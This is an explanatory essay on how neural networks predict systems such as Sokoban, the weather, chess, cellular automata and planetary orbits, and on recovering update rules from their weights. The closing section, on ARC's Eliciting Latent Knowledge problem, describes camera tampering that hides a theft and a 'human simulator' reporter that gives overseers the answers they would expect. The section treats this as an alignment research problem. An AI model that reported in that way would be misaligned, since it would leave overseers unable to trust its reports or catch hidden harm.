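Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Researchers have studied one type of network that plays Sokoban in detail. It runs its three layers three times before each move, for nine rounds of computation, and carries its activations over to the next move.

Probes can decode a plan from these activations. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that changing the plan inside the network changed its actions, and that the plan seemed to form through a search from both ends at once. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) could predict the network's actions about 50 steps in advance. They also found that the network often walked in circles at the start of a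 level, a behavior that training had rewarded and that allowed more rounds of computation before the network had to commit to a course of action.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) went on to work out much of the algorithm in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The network holds a set of maps of the board, each tied to a direction. A high value on a square in one of the "right" maps means a box on that square will go right. Small filters extend each box's path square by square, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it so that another can take its place.

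Erasing the stored values in the 59 maps that hold paths cut the share of levels solved by 58%, compared with 11% for the other 37 maps. Using what they had learned, the researchers strengthened the filters by a factor of 1.4, and the network solved a level on a 40 × 40 board, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

The filters encode where a box ends up after a push, which is part of Sokoban's update rule. The network holds the whole route at once and builds it partly backwards, instead of using the filters to simulate the board after each push in turn. Someone looking only for a sequence of future boards could miss the route.

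### AI weather models and the butterfly effect

AI weather models skip most intermediate states by design. A conventional forecasting model solves physical equations in steps of a few minutes. Google DeepMind's GraphCast predicts the weather six hours ahead, then takes its own output as the next input, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 passes. Huawei's Pangu-Weather includes a network that jumps 24 hours, so it can forecast a week in seven passes. These models simulate the weather on a scale of hours, but the computation inside one pass need not resemble what the atmosphere does in that time.

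Selz and Craig (2023) tested one consequence in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* In the real atmosphere, and in physics-based models, tiny disturbances grow very fast at first. This limits how far ahead anyone can forecast, however good the measurements are. Selz and Craig added tiny disturbances to Pangu-Weather's starting state and found that the rapid early growth was missing. If the model were right about this, better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely. With disturbances as large as today's measurement errors, Pangu-Weather behaved much like the physics-based models.

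Other tests went better. In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2024) gave Pangu-Weather starting states unlike its training data, such as a single disturbance in an averaged, steady atmosphere. It produced realistic storms and fronts. A patch of low pressure grew into an Atlantic hurricane only if it was strong enough, and never when they removed the moisture from the air. The model must therefore have done more than memorize past weather.

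The missing butterfly effect makes some later results hard to interpret. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*, adjusted GraphCast's starting states to fit the weather that followed and obtained forecasts with some skill beyond 30 days. They conclude that weather is predictable beyond the traditional limit of about two weeks. But if GraphCast lacks the butterfly effect, as Pangu-Weather does, its forecasts may stay skillful that long partly because it leaves out the processes that set the limit.

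### A patchwork of heuristics

A network that doesn't simulate may combine many rules of thumb, each of which works for some inputs, rather than use a shortcut. For an automaton, these might include "a stripe carries on as a stripe", "a white triangle this wide closes after so many steps" and "about half the cells in a disordered region are black". Together they would give predictions like those of Wolfram's network.

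There is evidence of such patchworks even for tasks with a simple exact method. Nikankin and colleagues found that networks can do arithmetic with collections of heuristics instead of a general algorithm. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025), which cites this work, shows that look-ahead and heuristics can exist in the same chess network and conflict.

Sandmann and colleagues worked out which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the winning move, but the network finally chose a different, usually quieter, move. The signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found were present in these puzzles too, so the network was still looking ahead. Its last layers overrode the result in favour of safe play. When the researchers shifted the activations in one layer to give less weight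 to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. Someone who took the look-ahead mechanism for the whole algorithm would have mispredicted the network's original move in all 8,648 puzzles.

Lin and colleagues describe a similar case. White could checkmate at once with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 29%. Switching off a feature that detected one of White's pawns, which had nothing to do with the checkmate, raised the probability to 91%.

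If a network predicts with a patchwork of heuristics, microscope AI may let people read individual heuristics and use them without the network. But there may be no intermediate states to find and no short description of how the network predicts. There may also be many heuristics, and they can fail without warning outside the conditions in which they worked during training.

### How to tell whether a network simulates

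Four tests help to distinguish these possibilities. Their typical results would be:

| Test | Simulation | Shortcut | Patchwork of heuristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for intermediate states | Found, in the right order | Mostly missing | Missing or incomplete |
| Change one intermediate state | Output changes as the update rule predicts | No such state to change | Output changes in some other way, or not at all |
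| Predict further ahead | Needs more sequential computation for every step | Needs little more | Gets worse, and extra computation helps little |
| Try unfamiliar starting states | Still accurate | Still accurate where the shortcut applies | Much less accurate |

If a network predicts rule 30 ten steps ahead, a researcher could train probes on each layer to read the true row at step five. The probes have to be too simple to compute five steps of rule 30 themselves, or they could succeed on any network that preserves the starting row. Running the same probes on an untrained network gives a baseline. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) takes a further precaution by decoding all the steps of an agent's plan at once, because a decoder that output them one by one could use the early steps to work out the later ones.

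Finding row five would still not show that the network uses it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) makes this objection to studies of language models that treat a readable future word as proof of planning. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) tested both whether the future word was readable and whether the model used it. Of the models it examined, only Gemma-3-27B formed a plan at the line break that affected its output.

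Rule 30 allows an unusually precise version of this test. With five steps to go, reversing the cell five places to the left of the target should always reverse the target. Reversing any other cell that can affect the target should reverse it exactly when running the true rule from the altered row does. A network that passed this test on many rows would almost certainly be using row five to compute its prediction.

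Burtsev's transformers needed two or three more layers for each extra step, which suggests simulation. A network that had found rule 90's shortcut would need at most about one more round each time the horizon doubled. But failure on the horizon test is weaker evidence than success, because a network can also fail at a long horizon when training never found the right solution, as may have happened with the 16-layer transformers in *Beyond Memorization*.

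For the last test, a researcher could train a network on random rows and then give it a row with a single black cell, or one of the carefully arranged rows from the proof that rule 110 is universal. A network that applies the rule should do equally well on all of them. Hakim and Masanam ran comparable experiments for weather.

Researchers have applied more of this procedure to the Sokoban networks than to any other system described here. They read the networks' plans with probes, and when they changed the plans, the behaviour changed too. Extra time to compute before the first move raised the share of levels solved. Researchers also ran the network on boards far larger than those in its training. The results show that the networks plan, but not by going through the game's states in order. A network can therefore do well on most of these tests without being a simulator in the strict sense,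 and only a search for the intermediate states can show whether it is one.

### When a network counts as running an algorithm

All of this assumes that there is a fact about whether a network computes a given intermediate state. Philosophers have long disputed this. An early proposal was that a physical system runs an algorithm if some mapping pairs the system's states with the algorithm's, so that the two change in step. Critics replied that if any mapping is allowed, almost any system runs almost any algorithm (the "triviality arguments").

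*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) also requires the mapping to respect interventions. Changing part of the network and then translating the result into the algorithm's terms must give the same answer as translating first and then making the matching change in the algorithm. The test of reversing cells checks this condition.

Even this condition can be too easy to meet. Geiger and colleagues describe a small four-input circuit that checks whether the first two inputs are equal, checks whether the last two are equal, and compares the two results. A second circuit also checks the first pair, but computes the final answer from all four inputs without checking the last pair separately. Comparing its final answer with its result for the first pair still reveals whether the last pair are equal. If researchers may redefine the circuit's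 parts this way, and redefine interventions to match, the second circuit counts as running the first one's algorithm.

The same could happen with a network that jumps straight from row 0 to row 10 of an automaton. An elaborate translation might recover row 5 from its activations, but the translation itself would be computing the row. Zwirn and Delahaye's limit on translation time guards against this. Geiger and colleagues suggest judging such questions by how well an explanation generalises and predicts. A researcher could choose a simple translation using one set of starting rows, then check whether it correctly predicts how changes to the network affect its output on rows the network has never processed.

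## How much structure the weights of a simulator hold

A network that simulates a system may need to store little more than the system's update rule, while one without enough compute to simulate must predict in some other way and may have to store much more. We can compare the two amounts in bits using epiplexity, a measure that Marc Finzi, Shikai Qiu and colleagues introduced in January 2026. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Su, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the amount of structure that a learner with limited computation can get out of data.

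### A two-part description of data

The definition starts from programs that assign probabilities to data and do so within a time limit T. Anyone can use such a program to compress. An outcome with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits to write down, so a cell that the program considers certain costs nothing and a fifty-fifty guess costs one bit. Someone who receives the program together with these bits can reconstruct the data exactly. The expected length of the whole message is

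|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits, X is the data, and E is the average over the data that the source could produce. Among all programs that meet the time limit, let P* be the one with the shortest message. Its own length is the epiplexity, S_T = |P*|. The remaining bits, E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], are the time-bounded entropy, H_T, which is the part of the data that stays unpredictable to P*.

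Suppose the data are 100 rows of 64 cells, and each row is the result of running an automaton for many steps from a starting row that the program can see. Here are three candidate programs, with invented lengths:

| Program | Time needed | Program length | Bits for the 6,400 cells | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give every cell a 50% chance of being black | Very little | 100 | 6,400 | 6,500 |
| Use a catalogue of patterns that gets 96% of cells right | Moderate | 2,000 | 1,550 | 3,550 |
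| Apply the update rule at every step | Most | 300 | 0 | 300 |

If T is so tight that only the first program finishes, S is 100 and H is 6,400. With more time, the catalogue gives the lowest total, and S rises to 2,000. Once T allows full simulation, S drops to 300 and H to zero. The total cannot rise as T grows, because a program that meets a tight limit also meets a looser one, but the structural part, S, can rise and then fall.

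### Why older measures miss this

Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs the data, however long it takes to run. By this measure a million rows of rule 30 are simple, since the program that generates them needs only the rule, the starting row and the number of steps. A million coin flips are about as complex as data of that length can be, although they contain no pattern to learn.

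Sophistication, a measure from 1988, is meant to separate structure from randomness. It counts only the bits needed to describe a set of which the data is a typical member. But it allows unlimited computing time, so a catalogue of patterns adds nothing to the measure if a short program could eventually produce the same data. Adding a time limit doesn't fix this, because a short general-purpose interpreter with a timer would then serve as the "structure" of every string, with the string's own fast program supplied as data.

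Charles Bennett's logical depth, from 1988, is the number of steps that a nearly shortest program needs to produce the data. If rule 30 is irreducible, the output of a long run is deep in this sense. Depth measures how much computation went into the data, but an observer who can't repeat that computation may still learn nothing from them.

### Estimating epiplexity from training

Nobody can search through all programs, so researchers use trained networks instead. They estimate how many bits it would take to describe the training that produced the network. They can't just count the bits in the weights, because a huge network trained on only a few examples has learned little.

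The simpler estimate needs only the training curve. At each step the network predicts some new data and then learns from them. Finzi's team takes the number of bits needed to encode those data using the network's current predictions, subtracts the number needed using the finished network's predictions, and adds up the differences over training. The sum is the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the loss falls in a straight line from 1 bit per cell to 0.4 over 10 million cells and then stays flat, the area is a triangle of 3 million bits. Random data produce a curve that never falls, and trivial data produce one that falls almost at once, so both give low estimates.

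The curve-based estimate is a heuristic. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a rigorous method, in which a student network generates candidate training examples and a teacher network, trained on real data, selects among them. A record of the selections is enough to rebuild the student, and each selection takes few bits to record where the two networks already agree. For language models trained with the best balance of size and data, the record came to about one bit per weight. The curve-based estimate is typically several times larger, but the two methods usually rank datasets in much the same order.

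With either method, the time limit covers training as well as prediction, so a network can't avoid the limit by doing its work in advance, as HashLife does. The usual estimate is six operations per weight for each training token and two for each predicted token.

### Three automata, 48 steps ahead

Finzi's team measured both quantities for three elementary cellular automata. They trained transformers with one to nine layers to predict a row of 64 cells 48 steps ahead. To produce the starting rows, they first ran the automata for 1,000 steps from random rows, which removed the less interesting early patterns. The estimates are for 100 million tokens of output.

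| Rule | New cell | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | NOT left | Low | Low |
| 30 | left XOR (centre OR right) | Low | High |
| 54 | centre XOR (left OR right) | High | Medium |

The networks quickly learned a shortcut for rule 15. Each step copies a cell from the left and reverses its colour, and after 48 steps the reversals cancel, so every cell has the colour that started 48 places to its left. Their loss did not fall on rule 30, but on rule 54 it kept falling slowly as they used more computation, which is the pattern that produces high epiplexity.

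Rules 30 and 54 use the same two operations and differ only in which cell takes which place in the formula. The length of the update rule therefore can't explain why the networks had so much to learn from one and nothing from the other.

The rule 30 result depends on the time limit. In another experiment by the same researchers, a transformer could predict rule 30 perfectly eight steps ahead. At 48 steps, the networks were too shallow to simulate the rule, as described earlier, and apparently learned no other way to predict it. A predictor with enough time could run the rule, which would give low epiplexity and no entropy.

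Finzi's team prove a theorem about a more extreme case, a pseudorandom generator that stretches a short random seed of k bits into n bits. No polynomial-time test can tell these n bits from coin flips with more than a tiny advantage ε. For polynomial-time observers who see only the output, the entropy H is at least n − 2 − nε and the structure S is at most a constant plus nε. A program that noticeably compressed the output could also tell it from coin flips, so nearly all n bits must be entropy. The whole message needs at most a constant more than n bits, which leaves almost no room for structure.

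So a generator can be a short, fast program, and a network trained on its output will still learn essentially nothing about it. The theorem assumes that such generators exist, as most cryptographers believe. It doesn't explain the rule 30 result, though, because those networks were given the starting row, which corresponds to the seed.

Hiding a few cells of the starting row has a different effect. The team ran rule 30 for only four steps on 32 cells and removed up to five cells from the network's input. With h cells hidden, the loss settled at h bits, the lowest possible value, but the computation needed to reach it grew exponentially with h, and epiplexity rose too. The exponential growth would fit a network that tries all 2ʰ ways of filling the gap and discards those that the later cells contradict. So a network that simulates from incomplete information may need to store a way to infer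 the hidden cells as well as the update rule.

A model can also learn something useful about a chaotic system whose exact future it can't predict. The Lorenz system is a set of three equations whose solutions trace a butterfly shape and in which tiny errors grow exponentially. Finzi's team gave a language model the starting state to 10 bits per coordinate and asked it to predict the state after enough time for error growth to erase about 43 bits of precision. The starting state barely helped, but the model still learned the butterfly shape, so it could predict which states were likely.

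### When simulation becomes affordable

The experiment most relevant to simulators uses rule 54 again, this time 64 steps ahead. One group of transformers predicted the final row directly. The other wrote out intermediate rows and read them back in, so it could reach the final row in several shorter jumps. The researchers call this second group "looped", although the loop runs through the output. The researchers counted the intermediate rows towards both the computing time and the length of the message.

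At small compute budgets, direct prediction gave a shorter message than the looped networks. Its epiplexity rose with the budget as the networks learned more structure, then eventually began to fall. Past a certain budget, the looped networks gave the shorter message, and both the total message length and the epiplexity dropped abruptly.

Only networks with 16 jumps of four steps each had this advantage. Two, four or eight jumps were no better than one. This may be partly because the merged lookup table has 512 entries for four steps but 131,072 for eight. The researchers similarly suggest that each of the longer jumps was still hard to predict, so splitting up the task saved too little to make up for the extra rows.

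They attribute the drop itself to the two groups learning different kinds of program. Rule 54 produces localised patterns that travel along the row and collide. A network that can't follow every step can still recognise these patterns in the starting row, estimate where they will go, and use what it has learned about collisions. Better predictions require more kinds of pattern and collision, so the program gets longer. A network with enough computation can replace all of this with a short rule and a loop.

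The travelling patterns will still appear in the simulator's output. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) trained a network to predict only the next row of rule 110, using rows of 32 cells. When applied repeatedly, the network reproduced the rule's moving patterns and their collisions.

Finzi's team uses this contrast to define emergence. They compare two observers, one with much less computing time than the other. A system is "epiplexity-emergent" if both observers need programs with about the same amount of structure to predict one step, but the observer with less time needs more structure to predict many steps, by a margin that grows without limit as the system gets larger. The researchers think the Game of Life may qualify but have not proved it. They see something similar in chess. A program that searches every line of play to the end is short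 but too slow to be practical, while the chess program AlphaZero needs far less computation but has a network with tens of millions of parameters.

*Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies epiplexity to simulated markets. A learner that sees only the simulated prices may have to discover mechanisms such as margin spirals and waves of forced selling. If the learner also receives the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the same prices can drop sharply.

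This result is awkward for microscope AI because the better a network can simulate, the less its weights may contain besides the update rule. The large-scale regularities that people most want to extract may be present only in networks that predict less well.

### What the curves leave open

The looped networks write out the intermediate rows, so we can see that they pass through them. The rest of the explanation is an inference from the curves. Finzi's team say that the drop occurs "likely by learning the simple, brute-force solution", and nobody appears to have published a study of the weights since. The closest work, *Spatial Induction Heads*, examines the internals of networks trained on a different task.

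It is less certain that the networks learned a catalogue of moving patterns. Direct prediction clearly led them to absorb many bits, but those bits could describe something else, such as a large collection of local statistics. Researchers could test this by probing for the type and position of each moving pattern, then overwriting one and checking whether the predicted row changes as it would if a different collision had occurred.

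The fall in epiplexity among the direct networks must come from comparing different networks, each the best for its budget, rather than from one network discarding its catalogue. Qiu and colleagues point out that their code for a network only gets longer during training, even if the network forgets some of what it learned. Larger networks may simply reach the same loss with fewer bits, as Qiu and colleagues found for text and images.

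The looped networks also had the advantage of training on the true intermediate rows, which were not in the direct networks' training data. If the data contained only starting and final rows, a network might keep building a catalogue even at budgets well above the point where simulation would work better.

Finzi's team call this situation uncommon. Rule 54 follows an exact rule that a small transformer can run, but for natural data they expect more computation to reveal more structure at any realistic budget. With the published scaling law for text, their formulas imply that epiplexity grows roughly as the 0.19th power of compute when compute is scarce, so ten times the compute gives about 1.5 times the structure. They accept that a vastly more powerful observer might replace all this structure with a simulation of basic physics, but doubt that any physical computer could run one.

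If they are right, the sudden loss of structure is not an immediate problem for networks trained on text or on most scientific data. It could matter sooner for systems that people already simulate from short rules.

### Bits and understanding

Epiplexity counts structure regardless of what it is about. For a trillion tokens of text and unlimited compute, the team's formula gives roughly 11 gigabytes. This is the curve-based estimate, so it is probably several times too high, but even a tenth of it would be far more than a person could read.

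There is some evidence that training on high-epiplexity data helps models with other tasks. *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (2024) found that models trained on more complex automata did better on later tasks. Su and colleagues call the link between epiplexity and such transfer "largely untested". They trained separate models on five sources of text and compared them on seven other tasks. The correlation between epiplexity and average score was 0.88, but with only five data points it just reached the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.05). When they used epiplexity to choose training data for a larger model, average accuracy was 43.3%, compared with 42.8% for the best existing method and 42.2% with no selection.

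Epiplexity is also better at coarse comparisons than fine ones. *PRECOCIAL* (2026), which searches for programs that generate useful training data, found that epiplexity separated broad types of program well. But in two of three searches, an earlier program had higher epiplexity than the final one, even though the final one led to better language models.

None of this tests whether people can understand what a network has learned. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) adds that epiplexity describes the structure available in principle, regardless of how learning proceeds. A particular network may have missed the best program or stored it in a form that is hard to read.

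Low epiplexity also doesn't prove that there is nothing worth extracting. The rule 90 shortcut fits in one sentence, so data from rule 90 have low epiplexity for any observer with time to use it. Data from rule 30 have low epiplexity too, for an observer with time to run every step. The time limit distinguishes the two cases. If S and H are both low when there is far too little time to simulate, a short and fast method of prediction must exist, which is what a user of microscope AI hopes to find. If they become low only when there is enough time to simulate, the short program is probably the update rule in a loop.

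When S is high, the best program is long, but it may still contain parts that people can use separately. For example, if a network has learned that two moving patterns destroy each other when they meet, someone could apply that fact to any row where those patterns are about to collide, without reading the rest of the catalogue.

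## Recovering the update rule and reading the simulated state

A network that simulates contains an update rule and a current state, and researchers might be able to read either. They have to work out the rule only once, because it is the same for every input. The state changes at every step and matters only for questions about that particular run.

### A rule read from weights

To recover the rule, a researcher first isolates the part of the network that computes a single step. This is easy if the network predicts only one step ahead or repeats the same layers for each step, and harder if each step has its own layers. *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning* (Bibin and Dereventsov, 2024) uses two models to predict the Game of Life two steps ahead. One applies the same 23-parameter network twice. The other joins two 23-parameter networks with separate weights, so a researcher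 would have to read both and check that they apply the same rule.

The researcher then either traces how the weights produce the output, or records many inputs and outputs of the isolated part and looks for a formula that fits them. Both methods produce a hypothesis, which needs testing on states that weren't used to form it.

The rule of Life is simple enough to read by hand. *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life* (Springer and Kenyon, 2020) gives hand-picked weights with which a tiny network computes one step exactly. Two units look at each cell and its eight neighbours. The first counts the live neighbours, adds 0.1 if the cell itself is alive, and subtracts 3. The second counts the live cells among all nine and subtracts 2. Both replace negative results with 0. The next layer subtracts ten times the first unit's value from the second's and again replaces negative results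 with 0.

| Live neighbours | Cell now | First unit | Second unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Dead | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Alive | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Dead | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Alive | 0.1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | Dead | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | Alive | 1.1 | 3 | 0 |

A result of 1 means the cell will be alive. The table contains the whole rule, because both units give 0 with fewer than two live neighbours, and the first unit keeps the result at 0 with more than four.

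The neighbour count is visible in the weights. Each unit gives all eight neighbours the same weight, so only the cell's own state and the number of live neighbours can affect the output, which reduces the 512 possible arrangements of nine cells to 18 cases. After reading the rule from the weights, a researcher could run the network on all 512 arrangements. Because the network computes each cell's next state from only that cell and its eight neighbours, this would establish what it does on any board, a complete check that few systems allow.

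Trained weights are less tidy than these. Standard networks usually have to be wider than this one to learn Life. Springer and Kenyon trained 64 minimal networks, and only three learned it. The extra units in a wider network would make the rule harder to read, since the counting might be spread across several of them.

*It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to learn Game of Life Dynamics* reports much better results for small networks whose activation function is an adjustable quadratic curve. All 128 networks learned the rule, with only 29 trainable parameters each. In Life, a cell will be alive at the next step exactly when its number of live neighbours, plus a half if the cell itself is alive, equals 2.5, 3 or 3.5. A quadratic suits this rule because a curve that peaks at 3 separates those totals from all the others. The usual activation function is flat and then rises, so making a peak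 takes two units with opposing effects. The successful runs ended with varied weights, so a researcher who had decoded one network would have to start again on the next, even though both had learned the same rule.

Some rules may also be easier to locate than others. In *Cellular automata as convolutional neural networks*, Gilpin (2018) trained networks on videos of randomly chosen automata and found that simpler rules produced networks with more specialised layers.

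### Searching for a formula

A planet's position can take any value, so its update rule can't be written as a table of cases. The usual tool is symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula. A program combines variables, constants and operations such as addition and division into candidate formulas, then keeps and alters the ones that fit the data well and aren't too complicated. The number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of variables, so the search is infeasible on most raw data.

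*Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez et al., 2020) used neural networks to divide the search for formulas into manageable parts. The graph network computes a "message" for every pair of particles, adds up the messages each particle receives, and predicts the particle's acceleration from the sum. Forces add up in the same way. After training, the researchers could fit one formula to the messages and another to the remaining computation. If there are a billion candidates for each formula, two separate searches cover two billion candidates, while a search for both formulas at once would cover a billion billion pairs.

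Whether the method worked depended on how the network was trained. In a two-dimensional simulation of gravity, when each message could contain 100 numbers, the true force accounted for only 0.4% of the variation in the most active parts of the messages. A penalty that discouraged the network from using many numbers raised this to 99%. The same penalty failed for electrically charged particles, but limiting each message to two numbers gave 95%. A network can therefore represent a force law in a form that is hard to recognise, and a small change in training can make it readable.

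Cranmer and colleagues also applied the method to a detailed simulation of dark matter, for which no exact formula was known. They obtained a new formula that uses the masses of nearby structures to predict how concentrated the dark matter is. The formula also worked better on unfamiliar data than the network it came from.

Two years later, in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) trained a graph network on 30 years of real observations of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. The network learned a mass for each body along with the force between them. The symbolic regression program then tested more than a hundred million formulas, and the one that best balanced accuracy and simplicity had the form of Newton's law of gravity.

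The formula's predicted orbits stayed closer to the real ones than the network's, which drifted away after several months. When the researchers replaced the network's force function with the formula and estimated the masses again, the average error in the masses fell from 9.1% to 1.6%. Masses remained hard to estimate for bodies that barely affect any others in the data, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons.

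However, Lemos and colleagues had built Newton's second and third laws of motion into the network, and had randomly rotated the data during training to teach it that direction doesn't matter. They think automated discovery will always need some assumptions like these.

### A force law that nobody had known

The test on gravity had a known answer. *Learning force laws in many-body systems* (Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues, 2023) applies a related approach to dusty plasma, a suspension of charged particles in an ionised gas. Physicists had approximations for the forces between the particles, but no precise law.

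The team tracked 9 to 18 plastic particles at a time in three dimensions. They trained three small networks together, one for the forces between particles, one for forces from the surroundings and one for drag. On held-out data, the combined prediction explained more than 99% of the variation in the particles' horizontal acceleration.

Two nearly identical particles floating at different heights could exert unequal forces on each other, one about twice as strong as the other. Physicists had predicted this asymmetry because ions streaming past a particle leave a positively charged wake beneath it. A particle's charge grew as a power of its mass, with an exponent that ranged from 0.30 to 0.80 and rose with gas pressure. Simple theory predicts a cube root, an exponent of about 0.33. The distance over which the force fades also depended on particle size, although theorists usually treat it as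 a property of the plasma alone.

An error in one of the three networks could offset an error in another, so a good overall fit doesn't prove that each network is right. To check for this, Yu and colleagues estimated every particle's mass twice, from its drag and from its interactions, and the two estimates agreed. They also tested the method on simulated particles that obeyed the cube-root rule, and it recovered the correct charges. The real plasma's deviation from the rule is therefore probably genuine, though they can't explain all of it.

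The standard equation for the force fits the network's output well but with visible systematic errors, so the most accurate statement of the law is still a curve that the network computes rather than an exact formula. People can plot the curve and compare it with theory, but outside the range of the measurements they have less reason to trust it than a simple equation.

### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

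In these physics studies, the researchers designed the network with a component to represent the force. A general-purpose transformer has no such component, and it may predict well without computing a force.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, reasoning that a model that already relied on Newton's law should easily learn to do this from a little data.

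It did not, and its predictions for our own solar system were poor when it was given 1% of the true forces as examples. The researchers also trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and applied symbolic regression to its predictions in five samples, which produced five different, nonsensical laws. In one, the force depended on a single mass through the cosine of a cosine, and did not depend on distance. Symbolic regression found the correct law every time when applied to a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

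This is evidence about what the transformer readily learns next, which is only an indirect guide to what it contains. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked inside the same model and found a more basic problem with how it represents position. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so the model had to learn from the data which bins were next to each other, and it learned this only roughly. A linear probe, which reads a quantity as a weighted sum of activations, recovered the bins' positions with an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clusters. Without an accurate position for a planet, the model can't work out its distance from the Sun, let alone the force.

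Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on a simpler task, with one planet per sequence. They gave these models the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the inputs during training, which stopped small errors from building up. The predictions improved. Whether the models represented forces precisely then depended on how many past positions they could see:

| Past positions visible | R² for the shape of the orbit | R² for the force |
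|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.998 | About 0.9 |
| 2 | About 0.9 | About 0.999 |

With a long memory, the model seems to take a shortcut by fitting an ellipse to the planet's path and continuing along it, as Kepler did. With a short memory, it seems to simulate the motion using Newton's laws, computing the force and then taking a small step. The shortcut gave more accurate long-range forecasts because a fit to many points is less sensitive to noise. Someone who interpreted only the best predictor would therefore find a fitted ellipse rather than a force calculation.

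An ellipse describes the orbit of any lone planet, but it doesn't hold when several large bodies pull on one another. The force law applies in both cases, so the more accurate network may not be the more informative one. But Liu and colleagues could probe for forces only because they already knew the law, and they did not extract a formula from the short-memory model. Their probes also don't show that either model uses the quantities they found.

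### What a recovered rule is worth

The rules of the Game of Life and the solar system were already known, so recovering them is useful mainly as a test of the method. The dusty plasma results and the dark matter formula are new knowledge, though the formula predicts a static quantity and is not an update rule.

A correct rule applies even to starting states far from anything in the training data. Lemos and colleagues point out that Newton's formula can describe a galaxy, while their network is accurate only for systems that resemble the one it learned from. People can also use the rule to work out what would happen if a planet were twice as heavy or a moon were missing.

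People who recover the update rule still have to compute each answer. Even with the law of gravity and good estimates of the masses, Lemos and colleagues had to calculate the orbits of their 31 bodies step by step. Life's rule is short, but because Life can run any computation, there is no general way to skip the steps there either.

### Reading the state in human terms

Someone who has to run the simulation anyway may as well ask questions about it while it runs, but its variables may not correspond to the things people ask about.

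Some concepts can be defined exactly in terms of the low-level state. In Life, a glider is a small pattern that travels diagonally, made of five live cells in one of 16 arrangements, with dead cells around them. Once researchers can read the board from a network's activations, a short program can find every glider, even on boards unlike any in training. But nobody can define a concept like "happy person" in terms of atoms.

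Even a network's simple variables can differ from the ones we would choose. Researchers have trained networks on records of Othello games and used probes to read the board. Vafa and colleagues note that the results depended on whether the researchers described each piece by its colour or by whether it belonged to the player about to move. Either description can be converted into the other if you know whose turn it is, but the conversion takes an XOR, which a linear probe can't compute. A researcher who chose the wrong description could therefore wrongly conclude that the network had no record of the board.

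The network may also keep less than the full state, and whatever it leaves out can't be recovered from it. Vafa and colleagues took models that predicted legal Othello moves and trained them further to output the board. The boards they produced often contained mistakes, but frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true ones. The original training had done little to make the models distinguish between two boards with the same legal moves.

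### The Eliciting Latent Knowledge problem

The translation problem is hardest when the network does make the distinction but people can't check the translation. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Alignment Research Center, 2021) describes this problem using a model that predicts what cameras will show after a series of actions. Some actions tamper with the cameras so that the footage looks fine whatever has happened. The model may represent the tampering in order to predict the footage, but people can't detect it from the footage.

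Suppose the cameras watch a diamond in a vault. ARC proposes training a "reporter", a second model that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People would label situations simple enough for them to judge, and training would adjust the reporter until its answers matched their labels.

Two very different reporters could match every label. A direct translator finds whatever the predictor uses to track the diamond and puts it into words. A human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted footage would believe. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC's announcement of a contest for solutions, describes the difference using Bayes nets, which are diagrams of how variables depend on one another. The predictor has one net and the person has another. A direct translator maps the predictor's hidden variables onto the person's. A human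 simulator carries over only the observations and infers the rest as the person would.

| Situation | Footage shows | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open theft | Empty stand | No | No | No |
| Theft hidden by tampering | Diamond | None, or a mistaken "yes" | No | Yes |

The two reporters perform equally well on the labelled data, so training cannot distinguish between them, and more labels of the same kind would not help. If the training data accidentally included some cases of successful tampering, the labels for those cases would be wrong, and training would favour the human simulator.

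A probe trained on human labels is a very simple reporter, and it has the same weakness even though it is too simple to imitate a person's reasoning. In every correctly labelled case, "a diamond appears on the screen" is true exactly when "the diamond is in the vault" is true. If the predictor represents both, the probe could learn to read either one, and it would get the same high score on more labelled examples.

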